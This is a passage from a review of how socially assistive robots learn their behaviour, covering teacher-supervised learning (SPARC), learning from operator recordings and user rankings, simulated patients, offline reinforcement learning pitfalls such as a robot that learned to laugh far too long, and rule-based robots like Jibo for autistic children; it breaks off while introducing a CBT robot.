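Senft and colleagues designed SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) to give the teacher control over every action. The robot begins with no policy, and the teacher operates it from a tablet. The robot records each action the teacher chooses and the situation at the time, and soon begins to propose actions. The teacher can accept a proposal, cancel it or choose another action. If the teacher does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal after a short delay. Senft and colleagues compare this to predictive text, which saves effort only when its guesses are good.

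SPARC was tested in two primary schools in Plymouth with 75 children aged 8 to 10. Each child sat opposite a Nao robot, with a large touchscreen between them, and played four rounds of a game about food chains. The screen showed ten animals that lost energy and died unless the child moved them to something they could eat. The robot could congratulate or encourage the child, repeat the rules, draw attention to an animal, or move an animal towards its food as a hint. The robot had 655 possible actions, counting every combination of animal and target, and described each situation with 210 numbers.

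Each of the three groups had 25 children. The passive robot gave instructions but no help during the game. The supervised robot learned through SPARC. The autonomous robot then used what the supervised robot had learned, with new children and no supervisor. The teacher was a psychology PhD student who knew little about machine learning and did not know the hypotheses, though she later became a co-author. She taught the robot for a little over three hours in total.

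The autonomous robot used only types of action that the teacher had demonstrated. Its timing, measured as the delay since a child last fed an animal, matched hers well, but how often it used each type of action did not.

Children discovered more correct animal-food pairs with either active robot than with the passive one. The Bayes factors were 512 for the supervised robot and 246 for the autonomous one, meaning that the data were hundreds of times more likely if there was a difference than if there was none. Children also kept the animals alive longer with the supervised robot than with the passive one, but the autonomous robot's advantage on this measure fell just short of the team's threshold.

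None of this led to measurably more learning. The team tested the children before, during and after the game, and calculated the share of the knowledge each child initially lacked that they had gained by the end. The average was 12% with the passive robot, 11% with the supervised robot and 14% with the autonomous robot, and the analysis favoured no difference between the three.

SPARC met its main goal of copying a teacher's behaviour safely and quickly. It is less clear whether that behaviour was worth copying. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written policy, or even a random one, might have done equally well. They also excluded children with special educational needs from the data, although those children did play with the robot.

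### Supervised learning with some of RL's vocabulary

SPARC stores a "reward" of +1 for an action the teacher chose or accepted and −1 for one she refused. It learns from these labelled examples to predict what the teacher would approve in the present situation. This is supervised learning rather than RL in the strict sense, because SPARC never estimates how an action will affect later rewards.

It does this with a form of nearest-neighbour matching. For each action, the robot finds the most similar stored situation in which that action came up, and multiplies the similarity by the stored reward. The gym robot described below used the same approach and measured similarity as:

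Similarity = 1 − the average squared difference between the two situations

Suppose a gym robot tracks only heart rate and progress through the session, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the current values are 0.8 and 0.5. The instructor once accepted "praise" at 0.7 and 0.5, so praise scores the similarity between the two states, 1 − (0.01 + 0) / 2 = 0.995. The instructor refused "speed up" at 0.8 and 0.4, which is equally similar to the current state, so "speed up" scores −0.995. The robot proposes praise if its score exceeds a threshold.

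SPARC also lets the teacher mark on the tablet which features of the situation matter for an action, and the robot ignores the rest when it looks for a match. Without this feature selection, 25 short sessions would probably have been too few for a robot that tracks 210 numbers.

Supervision and RL can also work together. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot by Gamborino and Fu that suggested ways to cheer up a child and let a human trainer choose among them. The robot used SARSA, an algorithm related to Q-learning, to learn which suggestions the trainer would pick. Moro and colleagues used demonstrations to teach a robot called Casper combinations of speech and gesture. Casper then used Q-learning to learn which combinations kept an older person with dementia focused on making tea, and it needed fewer interactions than with Q-learning alone.

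### A fitness instructor teaches a gym robot

Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot Deployment*, included a comparison with a hand-written policy, which the SPARC study lacked. The study ran for 11 weeks in a university gym. A Pepper robot coached people through Couch to 5km, a British health service programme that builds up from short runs to 30 minutes of running. Ten people aged 26 to 60 took part, and one dropped out.

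A fitness instructor worked with the researchers for 12.5 hours to decide what the robot should do and what information it should use, including heart rate, treadmill speed, personality scores and how people said they felt. The exercise programme set when people ran and walked. The robot had to learn when to offer praise, jokes, sympathy or comments on speed, and whether to sound positive, challenging or sympathetic. The instructor then taught the robot during real sessions by choosing actions and responding to its suggestions.

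The same instructor helped write rules for the comparison robot. He left out jokes and "speed up", partly because he could not say in general when they were appropriate, and partly because a badly timed joke could spoil a session and a badly timed "speed up" could be unsafe. This supports the argument for teaching, since he could recognise the right moment for a joke but could not write a rule for it. It also makes the comparison less even, because the learning robot could say a wider range of things.

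Participants first alternated between the learning robot and the rule-based robot, then trained with the learning robot alone. Towards the end, the learning robot ran 28 sessions for nine people without anyone choosing or vetoing its actions. Its mix of actions was close to the one the instructor had produced. It behaved significantly differently with two people who the instructor thought needed different approaches, while the rule-based robot treated them almost identically. Several participants said that the learning robot's comments had become more helpful or better suited to them.

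Winkle and colleagues concluded that the robot had learned what to do and for whom, but not when to do it. It made a suggestion every time it checked the situation, twice a second, and never learned that saying nothing was sometimes best. The researchers had to limit it to one action every 30 seconds, the same rate as the rule-based robot.

They suspect the cause was the simple matching method and the lack of a way to represent "do nothing". The similarity formula may also have contributed. Even if every feature differs by 0.3, which is a large difference on a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity is still 0.91, so nearly any situation resembles one in which the instructor acted.

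The results are preliminary. They are based on what the robot did and what participants said. Winkle and colleagues did not report whether either robot made people fitter or more likely to finish the programme.

### Learning from recordings of an operator

In many experiments with social robots, a hidden operator already controls the robot, a set-up known as Wizard of Oz. Knox, Spaulding and Breazeal (2016), in *Learning from the Wizard*, asked whether recordings of the operator's choices were enough to train a robot. Children aged 4 to 8 played with a robot and a tablet app about mixing colours. The robot had 30 actions, including emotional sounds, requests for a colour and doing nothing.

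The team recorded 29 sessions and divided them into steps of a tenth of a second, each described by 122 numbers. They used logistic regression, a standard supervised learning method, to estimate how likely the operator was to take each action at each step. The robot chose its actions at random according to those probabilities, so if the operator praised a child 5% of the time in a certain situation, the robot would too.

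Another 85 children then played with the tablet alone, with a robot controlled by a person, or with the robot that had learned from the recordings. With either robot, children chose to play for longer, smiled more and made more complex colours than with the tablet alone. The two robots did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures of behaviour. When asked, 53% of children with the autonomous robot thought a person was controlling it, compared with 47% of those whose robot did have an operator.

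The study found no significant difference between the robots, but a study of this size could miss a modest one. It also measured how the children played, not what they learned. The result is still encouraging, because the robot needed no teaching beyond the kind of sessions that researchers often run anyway. However, nobody could correct its mistakes as it learned. An operator can cancel a bad suggestion from SPARC, but when a robot is trained on recordings, its mistakes first appear when it is with a child.

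### Users who rank what the robot does

The teacher can also be the user. People disagree about how fast a robot should move when handing them a cup and how high it should hold the cup. Few could specify this in numbers, but most could say which of three attempts they liked best. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CMA-ES-IG, a method that learns from such rankings.

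They describe each behaviour by a short list of numbers and assume that a user's reward, R, is a weighted sum of them. The robot has to find the weights. People do not always rank consistently, so the model gives each option a probability of coming first:

P(option i comes first) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ)

If three options are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the user, the user ranks the best one first 67% of the time and gets the whole ranking right 49% of the time. If they are worth 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, the whole ranking is right only 19% of the time, close to the 17% expected from guessing. The robot therefore learns little from rankings of options the user values almost equally.

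One existing method, Infogain, picks options that are easy to tell apart and whose ranking the robot cannot yet predict. These options are informative, but they don't get better as the robot learns, so users see no progress. Another, CMA-ES, generates options around its current best guess and moves towards the ones people prefer. Its options improve, but they often look alike. CMA-ES-IG generates many options as CMA-ES does, groups them by similarity into three sets, and shows the user the centre of each set.

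Dennler and colleagues tested the three methods with 14 people aged 19 to 32. Participants taught a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to express happiness, sadness or anger. Their average ratings of how well the robot adapted, from 0 to 8, were 5.2 for CMA-ES-IG, 4.7 for CMA-ES and 4.5 for Infogain. CMA-ES-IG was also easier to use than CMA-ES, and participants clearly preferred it overall.

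People's preference for the process does not mean that the robot learned their wishes more accurately. In simulations, CMA-ES-IG was more accurate than Infogain when each behaviour was described by 16 or 32 numbers, but less accurate with four or eight. The real robots' behaviours were described by four and six. Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG came within 0.03 of the other methods' accuracy in four simulated robot tasks, but their own averages for one of these, choosing a robot's voice, differ by 0.05, with 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for Infogain.

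The participants were a convenience sample of university students, and the team says the method should next be tested with people with limited mobility. The method also needs a large stock of behaviours that already work, here 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures. This helps safety, because the robot only offers variations on things it can do. But rankings work best for matters of taste. A patient can rank three ways of holding a spoon much more reliably than three exercise plans whose effects will take months to appear.

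### The supervisor's time

The main objection is that a robot with a full-time supervisor saves nobody any work. The numbers of suggestions SPARC's teacher accepted, suggestions she rejected and actions she started herself stayed roughly constant across all 25 children, although Senft and colleagues had predicted that she would need to do less as the robot learned.

The teacher nevertheless said that her workload had fallen. At first she cancelled nearly everything to be safe, but by the twelfth session she was letting many suggestions through. By the end she found the robot easy to control and could type notes during sessions. But she also wrote that she still tended "not to let it carry out its suggested actions", even valid ones. The researchers attribute this to the robot proposing actions so often that she sometimes had no time to judge them. With only one teacher, we can't know how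 much of the change was due to the robot and how much to her.

The gym robot took more time to train. Winkle counted 151 training sessions with the instructor. If each lasted half an hour, that would be about 75 hours of supervision. The robot then ran 28 sessions by itself.

One reply is that the teacher only has to do this work once. The SPARC results partly support this, because three hours of teaching produced a robot that could play with 25 new children. But the gym robot worked alone only with people it had trained with, so a newcomer might need the instructor again. Better design could also reduce the teacher's work, for example by letting the robot stay silent or ask for help only when it is unsure. Learning from recordings avoids live supervision, and ranking moves the work to the user.

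These replies weaken the argument from accountability. A supervisor saves time only by watching less, and under SPARC an action goes ahead unless someone cancels it, so a distracted teacher approves everything by default. Winkle and colleagues partly addressed this by giving such actions a reward of 0, so that silence did not count as praise, but the robot still carried them out. In the autonomous stage of both studies, software accepted every suggestion. The robot's behaviour still came from a professional, but nobody approved each action before a child or a runner experienced it.

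Baraka and colleagues warn that teachers sometimes give dangerous instructions by mistake, and that several teachers may contradict each other. They recommend independent safety checks that block a harmful action no matter who asked for it. A therapy robot would need such checks even with an attentive therapist present, and would depend on them much more once the therapist left the room.

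## The case for learning before the robot meets the user

A learning robot makes its worst mistakes early, before it has learned much. If it trains in a computer simulation or on recordings of past sessions, patients don't have to experience those mistakes. Developers who favour this approach train the robot and examine the finished policy before introducing the robot to a user.

If a policy is small, people can examine it thoroughly before the robot meets the user. The physiotherapy coach ARI distinguishes 648 situations, so a therapist could in principle read a list of what it would ask for in each one. This check is impossible if the robot has yet to learn its policy from the patient.

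Simulation is especially attractive when trial and error would be hardest on the user. *Learning-Based Strategy Design for Robot-Assisted Reminiscence Therapy* (2021) applies Q-learning to a robot that prompts people with dementia to talk about their memories, using a model of how they respond. *A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia* (2021) also uses simulated conversations.

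### Building a simulated patient

A user simulator takes the robot's action and returns what a person might do next. To build one, developers decide which features of a person matter, collect examples of how people respond, and either turn the examples into rules or train a model to reproduce them. They usually add some randomness so the robot doesn't learn to suit one predictable user.

Bettosi and colleagues thought it too risky to collect these examples from patients, because nobody had yet validated the robot's policy. Instead, they had 33 clinicians play patients, a common method in medical training. The clinicians were 14 physiotherapists, 17 occupational therapists, an assistant practitioner and a physiotherapy student, with an average of 9.9 years of experience with arm injuries.

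Each participant played a patient with one of six levels of ability. Nearly all did two sessions, one in which the robot asked for about the right amount of exercise and one in which it asked for too much or too little. A researcher controlled the robot through a web page, while motion sensors on the participant's arm counted repetitions. The 63 usable sessions totaled 16 hours and produced 5,187 repetitions and 345 spoken answers about effort.

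A clustering algorithm then found three exertion profiles, based on how many of the requested repetitions people did and how hard they found them on a ten-point scale:

| Profile | Done when asked for too little | Effort | Done when asked for too much | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High performer | 106% | 1.3 | 87% | 4.4 |
| Average performer | 116% | 1.8 | 53% | 5.5 |
| Low performer | 102% | 2.4 | 18% | 6.0 |

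The simulator also uses the team's six daily patterns, which include steady, improving and consistently poor sessions as well as good days and declines.

Each simulated session starts with an exercise plan (for example, 18 sets of ten repetitions), an exertion profile and a performance pattern. For each set, the model adjusts the plan to fit the pattern and adds some noise to calculate how many repetitions the patient can manage. The patient then does the number the robot asks for, or as many as they can manage if that is fewer.

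The patient then rates the effort. The rating is 3 if the robot asked for exactly what the patient could manage. It rises towards 10 as the request approaches five repetitions too many, and falls towards 0 as the request approaches five too few. The exertion profile determines how steeply the rating changes.

Suppose the plan is ten repetitions, but the patient is having a bad day and can manage only six. If the robot asks for nine, the patient does six and reports high effort. The robot records that the patient completed 60% of the plan, so it can ask for less next time.

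Bettosi and colleagues trained the robot with PPO, a deep RL method, for 100,000 decisions, or 5,555 simulated sessions. The robot then averaged 13.8 points per session out of a possible 18, or about 0.77 per set. This result is hard to interpret because the team did not report a score for a simple rule, such as asking for whatever the patient managed last time.

The policy's choices are more informative than its score. When patients improved during the session, the robot asked high performers for an average of 0.56 repetitions more than they could manage, and low performers for almost exactly what they could manage. When patients were having a bad day, it started with its usual demands and cut them by the third set, to about six repetitions for low performers and seven for the others. Over the whole session, it still asked high performers for 1.1 repetitions too many. On a good day, it asked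 low performers for 0.76 too few.

The slow start on bad days happens because the robot doesn't know how the patient is feeling when the session begins. Bettosi and colleagues suggest adding a short assessment at that point. The simulator let the team find this fault without overworking any patients.

### What the simulated patient leaves out

The simulated patients are less affected by overwork than the ones the therapists played. In the published equations, what a patient can manage in one set does not depend on what the robot asked for in earlier sets, so a patient overworked in the first two sets is no weaker in the third. The robot loses some reward because the patient reports more effort, but the simulation leaves out the lasting effects of pushing someone too hard.

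The exertion profile affects only how hard the patient says the work was. In the simulator, low and high performers who follow the same pattern complete the same number of repetitions on average. When therapists played overworked patients, the low performers completed far fewer repetitions than the high performers. Simulated patients also never do more than the robot asks, never refuse and never end the session early.

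The therapists' performances also have limits. The robot asked for six repetitions per set whether the therapist was playing a patient with the right workload or an overworked one, so the difference between these sessions came from the therapists' idea of how an overworked patient behaves. The therapists have seen many such patients, so their idea is probably much better than a programmer's guess, but it may still be wrong about the patients who matter most, such as those who hide their pain.

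There seems to be no published trial with patients yet. In *Practitioner Insights of Autonomous Robot-Led Physiotherapy in the Community*, Bettosi, McKeever and colleagues (2026) report an evaluation with 32 healthcare practitioners that looked at how the robot would fit into clinical work and what stroke patients and people with muscle or joint injuries might need from it. They say they are working towards an evaluation with recovering patients.

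### A simulator trained on older people's behaviour

In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to train a Baxter robot to help someone find an object at home. The robot has to work out what the person wants and where it might be, then open drawers, point and hold things up for the person to check. The team also tested the robot with real people, though not with its intended users.

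The team had recordings of older people doing this task with nursing students, and trained a neural network to respond as the older people had. Since the recordings contained few misunderstandings, they added artificial ones. For example, in a quarter of the cases where the robot and the simulated user agreed about something, the software made them disagree, so the robot had to learn to recover.

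The robot first spent ten practice episodes learning to imitate the nursing students, then continued with deep Q-learning. A version without this preparation still performed worse after 10,000 episodes than the prepared version had at the start.

Twelve healthy adults then did 75 searches with the real robot, and 96% of the searches succeeded. Of the robot's 469 responses, 46 were unsuitable. The policy caused only about seven of these, and errors in recognising speech and gestures caused most of the rest.

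The learned policy was about as good as one the same group had written by hand. When the robot had understood the person, the learned policy chose correctly about 97.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the hand-written one. The older system had succeeded in only 85.7% of searches, but it also misheard people and misread their pointing much more often, so the improvement is weak evidence for the value of RL.

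Mehri Shervedani and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid writing a new policy by hand for every task. However, they acknowledge that each new task needs its own simulator, which requires recordings and a lot of development work. Some of the labour therefore moves from writing rules for the robot to building a model of the user.

### Learning from recordings alone

In offline RL, the robot learns from a fixed set of recordings rather than in a simulator. Each recording contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. A robot that only copies a human operator can at best match that operator. Offline RL tries to do better by working out which recorded actions led to the highest rewards.

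The main difficulty with learning from recordings is that it tends to overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the data. Suppose a tired patient always completes an easy exercise, which earns 1 point, and completes a hard one a quarter of the time, which earns 3. The hard exercise is worth 0.75 points on average, so the easy one is better. But if the recordings contain only two hard exercises with tired patients, there is a 44% chance that at least one was completed. The hard exercise would then average at least 1.5 points, and the robot would choose it. With 100 such exercises in the recordings, the chance of this mistake would be about 3%.

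Underestimates do much less damage than overestimates. If both hard exercises failed, the robot would undervalue them and choose the easy one, which is correct here. Q-learning always takes the highest estimate, so it picks out the actions whose estimates are too high. It also uses that estimate to update the value of earlier actions, which spreads the error. In deep RL, the neural network also produces values for actions that never appear in the data, and nothing in the data corrects those values.

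A robot that learns with a user would try the hard exercise, see it fail and lower its estimate. A robot trained offline can't make that correction until it is working with a patient. Recordings of a careful therapist are safe to collect because they contain few bad actions, but this also means they give the robot little evidence that those actions are bad.

### Robots that laugh too much

A robot that learned when to laugh shows how serious these errors can be. In *Speech Driven Backchannel Generation using Deep Q-Network for Enhancing Engagement*, Hussain, Erzin and colleagues (2019) studied backchannels, the nods, smiles, laughs and murmurs that show a listener is paying attention. They used about ten hours of recorded conversations between professional actors, treating one actor as the robot and the other as the user, then swapping the roles to double the data. Forty times a second, the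 software decided whether to laugh, based on the last second of the user's speech. The reward measured engagement by counting events such as eye contact, smooth turn-taking and backchannels.

The actors' longest laugh lasted 9 seconds. A policy trained with neural fitted Q iteration produced a single laugh of 198 seconds, and the longest laugh from the team's own method still lasted 46 seconds.

In *Batch Recurrent Q-Learning for Backchannel Generation Towards Engaging Agents*, also from 2019, the same team reported that actors laughed about 1.5% of the time, while the trained policies laughed more often than not. The researchers had to set a threshold to limit the policies' laughter.

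Rarity is probably not the only cause. Hussain and colleagues found that rewards in the recordings were higher around laughter, and they attributed the policies' frequent laughter to this. But people often laugh because a conversation is already going well. The algorithm could not distinguish cases where laughing made the other person more engaged from cases where both people were reacting to the same joke.

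Their evaluation method could not detect the problem either. To estimate how a new policy would perform without trying it on anyone, they gave more weight to stretches of conversation in which the actor had behaved as the policy would. Each step multiplies the weight, so if the policy is 1.1 times as likely as the actor to take each recorded action, the weight exceeds 20 billion after 250 steps. To limit this growth, the team used stretches of 250 steps, or about six seconds. The policy with the 198-second laugh scored 24.3 on this measure, higher than the actors' 23.2.

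The team then tested nods and smiles with people. In *Training socially engaging robots* (2022), participants played a storytelling game with an expressive robot head. The paper reports encouraging levels of engagement and positive comments, and calls the method a step towards robots that learn acceptable listening behaviour by themselves. The experiment again measured engagement through eye contact, turn-taking and backchannels, so it was more a test of whether the robot achieved its training goal than of whether people were better off.

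### Six algorithms and a game of draughts

In *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025) compared offline algorithms for a robot that plays draughts (American checkers). They eventually want such robots to help students with learning difficulties. The robot tracks whether the player is winning, losing or drawing, whether their face looks angry, happy or neutral, and whether a wrist sensor detects arousal. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. The robot can look angry, happy or neutral, and can make the game harder, make it easier or leave the difficulty unchanged, which gives nine actions. The reward combines the state of the game with the player's emotions.

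Five people each played against the robot for about 36 minutes while it chose its actions at random, producing 232 steps. These steps covered 63% of the 18 × 9 = 162 combinations of state and action, so the robot had no examples of about 60 combinations and an average of only two or three examples of each of the others.

Chu and colleagues trained six algorithms with 48 settings each. They then compared the total reward each algorithm predicted from the start of a game with the average total in the recordings, which was −1.36:

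| Algorithm | Average prediction | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | −0.39 | 0.23 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) | 0.32 | 1.44 |
| Double deep Q-network (DDQN) | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| Deep Q-network (DQN) | 0.75 | 1.81 |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 2.24 | 2.80 |
| Neural fitted Q iteration (NFQ) | 29.75 | 5.06 |

CQL came closest because it lowers its estimates for actions that the data do not support. BCQ considers only actions that are reasonably common in the data. DDQN reduces overestimation by using one network to choose an action and another to estimate its value. The predictions of BCQ and DDQN changed least when the settings changed, which is useful for developers who can't test many settings.

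NFQ, the algorithm that produced the 198-second laugh, was again the least reliable. One of its predictions was 323.68, which is higher than any possible value. Each reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so even an endless series of rewards of 1 would be worth only 100.

The experiment can identify wild overestimates like this one, but it can't show which policy is best. The robot earned the −1.36 by acting at random, and a good policy should earn more. If BCQ's policy would really earn 0.32 per game, its average prediction would be exactly right, but Chu and colleagues would count it as an error of 1.68. An algorithm that learned nothing and always predicted −1.36 would have an error of zero.

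The smallest errors are also best-case figures, because the researchers checked each training run about 50 times, kept the point at which the prediction was closest to −1.36, and then reported the best settings for each algorithm. The next step is to let the learned policies play against new people and compare them with a random robot and a simple rule. Until someone does this, there is no evidence that any of the six would make the game better for the player.

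Chu and colleagues describe offline RL as a way to avoid the risks of exploration. Their data still came from exploration, since five volunteers had played against a robot that acted at random. Random play is harmless in draughts, but few therapists would agree to collect data for an exercise coach this way.

### Language models as simulated users

A large language model can simulate a user without any recordings, which makes it an attractive replacement for simulators like these. Bettosi and colleagues suggest that language models could make their simulated patients less rigid. Recent experiments with text-based assistants give some idea of how well this might work for robots.

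*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in the same 165 customer service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They gave all the necessary information at once, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining as a person would. They also rated the service too highly. On a scale of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76, while different groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

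A robot coach trained on patients like these would get little practice with someone who is confused, annoyed or unwilling to continue.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant by RL with different simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare the results. When the simulated user was a language model told to play a person, the assistant earned more reward in training, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulator was a model trained on what real users had written, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

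Giving the role-playing model varied personalities helped, but not enough to match the simulator trained on real users. A larger role-playing model made no clear difference.

These two studies appear to conflict. Zhou and colleagues gave a fairly low similarity score, 62, to UserLM-8B, which was trained to imitate users in much the same way as the simulator that worked best for Suh and colleagues. The difference in tasks may explain this. A simulator may also be useful for training without seeming very human on such a scale. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) supports judging simulators by their results, and calls better performance with real people "the ultimate test".

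### Narrowing the gap

Physical assistance has a similar gap. In *GenPHRI* (2026), robots trained in simulation completed 92% of a scratching task with simulated people and 79% with real ones. Researchers can reduce such gaps in several ways, most of which can be combined.

Developers can vary the simulator so that the robot can't rely on the habits of a single artificial user, as Mehri Shervedani and colleagues did with their artificial misunderstandings. This protects only against the kinds of variation that developers think of. It would not have helped ARI to learn about lasting fatigue, for example, unless someone had added fatigue to the model.

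Testing the robot on a simulator it wasn't trained on also helps. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with a simulator based on real users, which matched their failure to improve with real people. A robot's developers could run a similar check with little extra work. Bettosi and colleagues tested their policy on the same patient model they had used to train it, but they could build a second model from other clinicians' performances and see whether the policy still works.

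Better data about people should help too. Clinicians can supply knowledge that is missing from ordinary recordings. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users partly on people's reports of what they were thinking, because conversation logs rarely show why someone said something. For vulnerable users, though, the most useful data would come from the users themselves, and researchers find this data the hardest to collect.

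The remaining option is to let the robot keep adjusting after it meets the user. A policy from a simulator gives it a reasonable starting point, so it should need far less exploration than a robot that starts from nothing. Bettosi and colleagues plan to have their robot, ARI, track patients over several sessions. But each adjustment moves the robot away from the policy that its developers examined. The developers could limit the difference, for example by letting the robot depart from the tested policy by no more than one repetition per set until a therapist has reviewed the results. That would be enough to correct most of the average errors in the simulated sessions, but not the errors in the first sets of a bad day, when ARI may ask for three or four repetitions too many.

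## The case for robots that do not learn by trial and error

Some developers leave out reinforcement learning so that a robot's behaviour stays close to what they tested. Their robots follow written rules, or use a language model to generate speech within a fixed exercise, and do not experiment on the user.

Robots that do not learn by trial and error are most attractive when the users are vulnerable. A young child or a person with dementia may not notice that a robot has started to behave differently. If the robot follows written rules, a therapist can read them beforehand, ask the developers to change one, and expect the same behaviour next week. When something goes wrong, the developers can look up the rule that caused it, whereas with a learned policy they would have to work out which of many experiences had shifted its estimates.

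A robot that does not learn by trial and error can still adapt, often faster than one that does. The robot tutor Kiwi needed more than 100 games to begin settling on a level. A rule that moves a child up one level after each good game can take the child from level 1 to level 5 in four games.

The researchers who built the robots below rarely argue against RL. They just didn't use it, so their studies mostly show whether such a robot can work, not whether one that used RL would have worked better.

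### A month of games with fixed thresholds

The strongest evidence for simple adaptation comes from a home study with autistic children. *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues, 2018) describes how 12 children aged 6 to 12 spent a month with Jibo, a tabletop robot about 30 cm tall. Fourteen families had enrolled, but one withdrew because a caregiver fell ill and another because of technical problems with the installation.

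Each day for 30 days, the child and a caregiver spent up to half an hour with the robot, Jibo. It told a story and then led three games on a touchscreen. It was also meant to encourage joint attention, which is when two people attend to the same thing and are aware of doing so. Jibo would look at the child, then the screen, then the caregiver, to prompt the child to follow its gaze.

There were six games. In "Story", the child decided what a character was feeling. In "Rocket", one player built a rocket and had to describe it well enough for the other to build the same one. In "Train", the child followed the robot's instructions in the right order. Four of the games had several levels of difficulty, between four and eight, and the robot chose the next level by a fixed rule:

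- more than 75% correct: go up a level
- less than 25% correct: go down a level
- anything in between: stay

A child who gets eight out of ten answers right moves up a level, and stays there if they get only five right in the next game. The rule needs no estimates or random choices, and a parent could check it by hand.

One obvious weakness is that a child who keeps getting three out of ten answers right stays at the same level indefinitely, although the game is clearly too hard.

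The children completed 540 games, or 45 each. At that rate, Kiwi's method would have taken more than two months to begin settling on a level. With the fixed rule, every child had reached the top level of the easiest game, "House", by the end of the study. The figures for the other three games were 86% in "Story", 67% in "Train" and 58% in "Rocket". This is good progress, but it also means the robot ran out of harder levels for many of the children.

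The children did not seem to tire of the robot. Caregivers rated each day how easy it was to engage the child, and these ratings showed no trend. Sessions lasted 27 minutes on average at the start of the month and 25 at the end, but this is weak evidence of enthusiasm because the software ended every session at 30 minutes and the families had agreed to play daily.

### What changed in the children

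A researcher tested each child's joint attention four times, without the robot. Nine children had usable scores:

| Time of test | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.9 |
| The day it arrived | 15.7 |
| Its last day | 20.9 |
| 30 days after it left | 18.2 |

The children were all in full-time schooling with intensive special education, so they might have improved anyway. To check for this, the researchers tracked them for a month before the robot arrived and found no improvement. Scores then rose by a statistically significant 5.2 points during the month with the robot. The month without the robot makes the design stronger than that of Clabaugh and colleagues, who did not measure how the children in their study progressed without Kiwi.

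The gain is uncertain, partly because its size depends on the starting point. The score on the day the robot arrived was the lowest of the four, so measuring from that day gives the largest possible rise. Measured from the first test, the rise is 4.0 points. A month after the robot left, about half of the gain had gone, and what remained was no longer significant.

Scassellati and colleagues took this decline as further evidence that the robot had caused the improvement. That is reasonable, but nine children who happened to do well on one day would produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledged that practice at the test may have helped. They called the study an "open-label pilot", meaning everyone involved knew which treatment the children were getting, and asked for randomised trials with control groups.

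The caregivers' ratings of the child's eye contact with them also rose, from 3.0 to 3.75 on a five-point scale. All 12 had given a 3 on the first day, which suggests they were using the midpoint to mean "about the same as usual". They knew what the robot was for, and a month of daily questions about eye contact may have made them look for it.

Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati (2025), in *Gaze Behavior During a Long-Term, In-Home, Social Robot Intervention*, later used software to analyse where people looked in the session recordings. The children turned towards their caregivers more often in the last week than in the first. But the robot directed their gaze towards the caregiver during these sessions, so the children may only have got better at following its cues. The later paper also gives different figures for the sample, reporting 13 children and 156 hours of interaction, compared with 12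 children and 127 hours in the original.

Children with lower non-verbal reasoning scores made the largest gains in joint attention, but they also started with lower joint attention scores, so they had more room to improve. Their larger gains are therefore not enough to conclude that a quick, simple rule spared them the long wait that weaker children had with Kiwi before reaching a suitable level.

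The study did not test a version of Jibo that kept the difficulty constant or one that learned by RL, so it cannot show that the thresholds helped. Scassellati and colleagues say they could not separate the effect of the robot from that of the games. They also call their adaptation method "simplistic" and expect a more detailed model of each child to help more.

These problems are common in the field. *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*, a 2024 review, found that few studies compared children's progress with a robot to their progress with a person, and that many had small samples. The Jibo study does show that a robot with very simple adaptation can run in family homes for a month without supervision. In 279 sessions, families called the help line eight times, and only two of the calls were about a real fault, which occurred when an online software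 library that the robot depended on suddenly disappeared.

### Recognising what a person is doing

Thresholds are common in other assistive robots. *PovNet+* (Robinson, Pashangpour and colleagues, 2026) mentions their use in exercise coaching, cardiac rehabilitation and help at mealtimes, where experts set limits on measurements such as posture or heart rate. The paper's own robot, Leia, instead uses a neural network to recognise everyday activities, such as eating or taking medicine, and decides from this when to offer help.

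The software first tracks 19 joints of the person's body and calculates their average movement. If the movement falls outside the range seen in training, it treats this as something other than a daily activity, such as fidgeting. Otherwise, the network combines the person's movements with the objects in view, so that a hand moving to the mouth near a fork suggests eating. It then compares the result with known activities to determine whether the person is doing one of them normally, doing one unusually, or doing something new.

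This check addresses a fault in older systems, which assign every movement to a known activity. Someone walking between rooms may then get instructions for a task they are not doing. Robinson and colleagues warn that such mistaken help can confuse people and make them doubt the robot.

Leia learns without trial and error. During use, it adds new examples of each user's activities to its records, and these affect how it classifies later activities. It receives no reward and does not try out different kinds of help to see what happens. A robot that never explores can therefore still behave differently in its second month than it did when its developers tested it.

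### Language models inside a fixed exercise

Rules work well for choosing a level of difficulty but badly for conversation, because nobody can write a reply to everything a person might say. A large language model can compose a suitable reply to most things, but it might also say something unsuitable. Developers therefore often let it choose the words while ordinary software controls the task.

In *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026) describe a recent example from Matarić's laboratory, which also produced Kiwi. Blossom, a soft robot that costs about $400, guides anxious students through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts, and it relies on homework between sessions.

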